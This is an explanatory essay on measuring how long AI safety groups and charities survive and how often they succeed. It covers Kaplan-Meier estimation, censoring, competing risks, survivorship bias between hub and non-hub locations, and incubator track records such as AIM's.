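A list of closures is not enough to show how long groups last, because one also has to know how many groups of each age could have closed. Charizone found that more than 70 percent of charities that closed had been operating for at least ten years, but new charities could still be more likely to close. Suppose there are 1,000 old charities and 50 new ones, and in one year 30 of the old ones and 10 of the new ones close. Old charities account for three quarters of the closures, yet a new charity is nearly seven times as likely to close.

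The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method in medicine, tracks that number. In an invented cohort of ten AI safety groups, one closes at year 1, two at year 2, and one at year 4. The researcher last sees two others at year 3 and can't find out what happened next. The remaining four are still open at year 5, when the study ends.

| Year | Groups still under observation | What happens | Share that gets through | Estimated survival |
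|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 closes | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 close | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 drop out of sight | | 0.70 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 closes | 4/5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 still open | | 0.56 |

At each closure date, the researcher works out what share of the groups under observation got through, then multiplies the shares together. If d groups close out of n at each date, the estimate is:

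S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for all closure dates up to t

Here that is 9/10 × 7/9 × 4/5 = 0.56, so an estimated 56 percent of groups survive five years. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, points out that if researchers don't lose track of anyone, the formula reduces to the number surviving divided by the number who started.

The six groups with no closure date are censored, meaning that observation stopped before anyone saw them close. As *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains, a censored case stays in the denominator until it drops out and never appears in the numerator. The two lost groups therefore correctly count as survivors of years 1 and 2 and don't affect year 4. The number under observation falls by the closures and by the losses, so at year 4 it is 9 − 2 − 2 = 5. The same method works for other lengths of time, such as the hospital stays in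 *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay*.

Cruder methods give a survival rate of 40 percent if the two lost groups are counted as closed, 60 percent if they are counted as open, and 50 percent (4 of 8) if they are left out. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.56 makes better use of what the researcher saw, but with only ten groups, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.81.

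The method also assumes that the groups the researcher lost track of were no more likely to close than the ones still being followed. For AI safety groups this is probably false, because a group that is falling apart stops answering emails and lets its website lapse. If both lost groups closed in year 4, the true five-year survival was 40 percent and the estimate was 16 points too high. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if the researcher loses track of a group because its founders took good jobs at a company that doesn't let them talk.

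Losing track of a small share of a sample can change the results a good deal. *Using a Counting Process Method to Impute Censored Follow-Up Time Data* uses an illustrative dataset of 250 cancer patients, about a tenth of whom had censored follow-up times, mostly early in the study. The estimated five-year survival was about 26 percent, compared with about 18 percent when everyone had simulated complete times.

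People don't drop out of trials at random either. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a review which found that, when participants knew which treatment they were getting, those in the control group dropped out significantly more often. The obvious explanation is disappointment. An organizer whose grant application failed may be less willing to answer a researcher's survey for much the same reason.

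The best remedy is to pick some of the lost groups at random and search for them much harder. Suppose 30 of 100 groups are missing. The researcher draws ten of the 30 by lot and pays someone in each group's city to ask around. If eight of the ten turn out to have closed, a fair guess is that about 24 of the 30 have. Choosing the ten easiest to find would bias this estimate.

Groups that the researcher discovered late also need a correction. Suppose three of the four groups still open at year 5 were listed only because a directory included them when they were 18 months old. If they had closed at year 1, they would never have been listed, so they should enter the table only at 18 months. Year 1 then has seven groups under observation instead of ten, and the estimate becomes 6/7 × 7/9 × 4/5, or 0.53 instead of 0.56.

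### Closing, changing purpose and moving

A group that moves from Warsaw to London hasn't closed, but it can no longer close in Warsaw. Statisticians call moving and closing competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the other from happening in Warsaw. Treating the groups that moved as though the researcher had lost track of them gives a misleading estimate of how likely groups are to close.

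Suppose 20 groups start outside the hubs. In the first year, four change purpose and three move to a hub. Of the remaining 13, eight close over the next four years and five carry on as before. Overall, 40 percent of the groups closed, 20 percent changed purpose, 15 percent moved and 25 percent were unchanged. But a Kaplan–Meier estimate that censors the seven groups that moved or changed purpose gives a closure rate of 62 percent (8 of 13). This estimates how many groups would close if none could move or change purpose, assuming those seven would have closed as often as the rest. If the stronger groups are the ones that move, the estimate is wrong even for that hypothetical case.

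When follow-up is incomplete, the researcher can still get shares that add up. For each year, the researcher multiplies the estimated chance that a group reaches that year without closing, moving or changing purpose by the share of such groups that close that year. The sum of these products across the years is the chance that closure happens first. The same calculation gives the chances for moves and changes of purpose, using the rule for coding changed groups that the researcher chose earlier.

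None of these events shows whether a group did any good, so success needs its own column. The Center for Effective Aid Policy came out of the 2022 programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, a London incubator now also called Ambitious Impact (AIM). A little over a year after the Center started, two Dutch parties committed in their election programmes to send a larger share of aid to the poorest countries, as it had been asking. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists a very similar result among its top highlights: New Zealand's Green Party included a request from Animal Policy International, another of the incubator's charities, in its manifesto. If getting a request into a party programme counts as success, both groups succeeded, although the Center has since closed.

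The director of the closed group would not call it a success. The centre had started with $160,000, and its plans with officials repeatedly stalled after the first meeting. One of its advisers thought that more time and better work could have got wording on cost-effectiveness into the Dutch coalition agreement. A group that closes loses the chance of a late success, so the researcher should judge all groups at the same age, say three years after they started, whether or not they lasted that long.

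The Maternal Health Initiative, another group from the same incubator, closed because its founders concluded that its work was not among the most cost-effective available, a reason most donors would admire. It had tested two ways of adding contraceptive advice to routine appointments in Ghana for women who had recently given birth. After the pilots ended in December 2023, the founders shut the organization down and passed its money to others.

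A study can show such cases by reporting survival and success together. In the earlier example of 50 groups, 12 succeeded and are still open, 8 are open but haven't succeeded, 3 succeeded and then closed, and 27 closed without succeeding. Readers can calculate the survival rate (40 percent) and the success rate (30 percent) from these counts, but they can't tell from the two rates alone how many groups fall into each of the four categories.

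### When leaving out failures distorts the comparison

Many donors mainly want to know whether the success rate is lower outside the hubs than inside them. If leaving out closed groups inflates both rates by 20 percentage points, the gap between them is still correct. If it inflates them by different amounts, the gap is wrong only by the difference between those amounts.

The error for each place is c(S − D), as before: the share that closed times the gap in success between survivors and closed groups. Writing n for non-hub and h for hub, the error in the comparison is:

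cₙ(Sₙ − Dₙ) − cₕ(Sₕ − Dₕ)

A positive result means that looking only at survivors flatters the non-hub groups, and a negative one means that it flatters the hubs. Here are two invented cases:

| | Share that closed | Success among survivors | Success among closed groups | True success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, non-hub | 70% | 60% | 10% | 25% | 35 points |
| Case 1, hub | 40% | 60% | 20% | 44% | 16 points |
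| Case 2, non-hub | 40% | 50% | 20% | 38% | 12 points |
| Case 2, hub | 60% | 70% | 10% | 34% | 36 points |

In the first case, the hubs are 19 points ahead overall, but a donor who looked only at survivors would conclude that location makes no difference, because survivors do equally well in both places. In the second, a group that starts outside the hubs is slightly more likely to succeed, even though the hubs' survivors are 20 points ahead.

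There are reasons to expect the first case. Money is harder to get outside the hubs, so more groups there may close before they achieve anything. Charity Entrepreneurship says that new charities struggle most for funding after their first grant and before they are well established, especially if they have few contacts in cities such as London and San Francisco. It bases this judgement on watching many charities, not on a count. If it is right, the difference would appear mainly in the second and third years, and a study that stopped after twelve months would miss it. Closed groups outside the hubs also leave fewer accounts, so a donor who tries to include failures will find the Center for AI Policy in Washington but probably not a think tank in Jakarta that closed the same year.

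The second case is plausible too. Far more people start groups in the hubs, and the best of a large number will be more impressive than the best of a small one. If one group in 50 is outstanding wherever it starts, 300 groups in the hubs will produce about six outstanding ones, while 50 elsewhere will produce about one. Journalists, podcasters and donors hear about the six. The other 294 are easy to forget, partly because a founder who fails in Berkeley can be working for somebody else a month later.

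Hubs also attract people who gained their experience elsewhere. In June 2026, AIM announced that it would stop running its programme for for-profit startups, which had launched 24 of them, and suggested that a successor aiming for very large companies might be based in San Francisco. That may be good advice, but such moves can make hubs look better in comparisons. If someone fails with a first group in Warsaw and learns enough from it to succeed with a second in London, the success is credited to London, while Warsaw's record shows only the failure.

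Nobody has measured the closure rate for AI safety groups in either place, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. The researcher needs a list of hub groups as complete as the list of non-hub ones. Comparing a European and Asian cohort that includes closed groups with a directory of active groups in Berkeley would correct for survivorship bias only outside the hubs, and make the hubs look better than they are.

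### Matching non-hub groups with hub groups

Even with two complete lists, the groups may be too different to compare directly. Suppose groups that start with a grant succeed half the time, and groups that start without one succeed a fifth of the time, wherever they are. In the hubs, 80 of 100 groups start with a grant, so 44 succeed. Outside the hubs, only 20 of 100 start with a grant, so 26 succeed. The success rate is 18 percentage points higher in the hubs only because more groups there start with a grant.

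The researcher can deal with this by matching each non-hub group with a hub group that started in the same year, did the same type of work and had about the same amount of money. The year matters because a group that started just before FTX collapsed had worse luck than one that started a year after. The type of work matters because a reading group and a policy institute have different chances of, say, placing a researcher. The researcher should match only on what was true at the start, and choose from all the hub groups, including those that closed. Matching on present staff numbers would pair survivors with survivors and bring the bias back.

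Whether to match on starting funds depends on who will use the comparison. A donor who would give the same $100,000 to a group in Prague or in London wants to know how the two would do with equal money, so matching is right. But $100,000 pays for less time in London than in Prague, so the donor may want to match on months of salary instead. A founder deciding where to live might choose London because money is easier to raise there, and matching on funds would remove part of the advantage they want to measure.

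Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The most determined founders may be the most willing to move to London, and would have done well anywhere. Founders who went to Oxford may know five donors before they start. Some groups, such as a course taught in Tagalog, will have no match in the hubs, and the researcher has to leave them out and say so. Counting job placements favours the hubs, where most of the jobs are. The researcher could count jobs in any location and add a second criterion, such as papers or policy texts, that depends less on the local job market.

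### What incubators report about their own cohorts

Incubators could provide some of these figures without a new study. An incubator knows every organization it launched and when, which is what an inception cohort requires. AIM is the best documented example, though its charities mostly work on global health and animal welfare.

By early 2023, AIM had launched 23 charities in four years. *After launch how are CE charities progressing* estimated that 40 percent of its charities matched or beat the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields, another 40 percent were in a steady state, and 20 percent "have already shut down or might in the future". One commenter called these rates implausibly good, and another would have expected closer to 5 percent to do so well. AIM agreed that outside evaluation would be better than its own.

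It is hard to get a closure rate from this because the last category mixes charities that had closed with charities that might, and a reply makes clear that one in five was AIM's general expectation. Every new charity also counts as steady for its first year, so a fast-growing programme will always have plenty of steady charities.

Later figures include judgements by outsiders. In December 2024, AIM had launched more than 40 charities and listed six, at most 15 percent, with reviews or grants from independent organizations. By March 2025, nine charities had received money from GiveWell, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025* (2025). GiveWell looks for highly cost-effective global health programmes, and the nine were almost 20 percent of all the charities launched. This is unusually good evidence because an outsider judged which charities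 succeeded and the percentage is based on every charity launched, including those that have closed.

A fifth is compatible with AIM's estimate of 40 percent, even though it is only half as large. More than half of the charities were under two years old in December 2024, and the youngest on the list of six had started in 2021. About a quarter of the outside reviews that AIM knew of were not public. GiveWell also wouldn't fund a charity for farmed fish, however good it was. A fairer comparison would include only the health charities and count how many had GiveWell funding within, say, four years of starting.

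AIM could make this possible by publishing a table of each charity's start date, end date if any, and outside reviews. Its track-record page has only highlights, and the two closures described above are public because the founders wrote about them. By 2025 the incubator had launched over 50 charities, which had raised more than $68 million, but Giving What We Can says in *AIM* that it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has directly assessed the incubator itself.

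These rates are probably too high for a typical AI safety group, because AIM selects its participants. It picks 10 to 20 people for each programme from thousands of applications, does much of the research behind their ideas, and introduces them to donors. The nine charities it launched in the year to March 2025 shared about $1.3 million in first grants. Many work in places like India and Nigeria, far from the hubs, but they start with a hub's contacts, which a group of three volunteers in Sofia doesn't have.

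AI safety has a smaller cohort of its own. Catalyze Impact's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* lists the organizations that took part in its first incubation programme, in London in the winter of 2024–25. The programme accepted both companies and nonprofits, with founders from all over the world. Catalyze Impact published the names at the beginning, so the list still includes any that later failed. At least one, Wiser Human, gave London as its base and so counts as a hub group. A researcher would have to check where the others were based.

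The groups are now almost two years old, and following them up would take a few days. But with only 11 groups, even if all are still open, a group's chance of closing within two years could be as high as 24 percent, because at that rate all 11 would survive about one time in 20.

### How many groups a comparison needs

Suppose the true success rate is 30 percent outside the hubs and 45 percent inside them. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of groups needed in each place is roughly:

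n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 30 and 45 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 160 groups in each place and 320 in all. With only 40 in each, the study would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Forty would be enough if the rates were 30 and 60 percent, so a small study can reliably detect only a very large gap.

Extra hub groups can make up for a shortage of non-hub groups, but only to a point. With 100 non-hub groups, the study would need about 320 hub groups. With fewer than 74 non-hub groups, no number of hub groups would be enough, because the non-hub rate would be too uncertain.

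It is doubtful whether 160 suitable non-hub groups exist. The directories described earlier each list between about 110 and 170 organizations and projects, including those in the hubs. They leave out most closed groups and many small ones, so the real number of attempts is larger. A worldwide count that included student and volunteer groups over several years might well reach 160, but a cohort limited to funded groups in Europe and Asia that started between 2022 and 2024 almost certainly would not.

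The formula also assumes that the groups' outcomes are independent, but AI safety groups often depend on the same few donors. If each funder supports ten groups, and the outcomes of those ten have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many groups, or about 300 in each place.

Missing outcomes are a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix them. Suppose the researcher finds 160 groups in each place but can't learn what happened to 32 of them in each. Among the rest, 58 hub groups and 38 non-hub groups succeeded, which gives the expected 45 and 30 percent. Depending on what happened to the missing groups, the hubs' success rate could be anywhere from 7.5 percentage points lower to 32.5 points higher. Learning the outcomes of half the missing groups would help more than adding another hundred groups with the same share of outcomes missing.

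Estimating the non-hub rate on its own is much easier. About 80 groups are enough to estimate a rate near 30 percent to within 10 points either way. If the list contains every group that started, the past rate has no sampling error, and the 10 points describe only how well it predicts the chances of similar groups in future. The non-hub rate alone would be enough for a donor who has already decided to fund something in Jakarta and wants to know what to expect.
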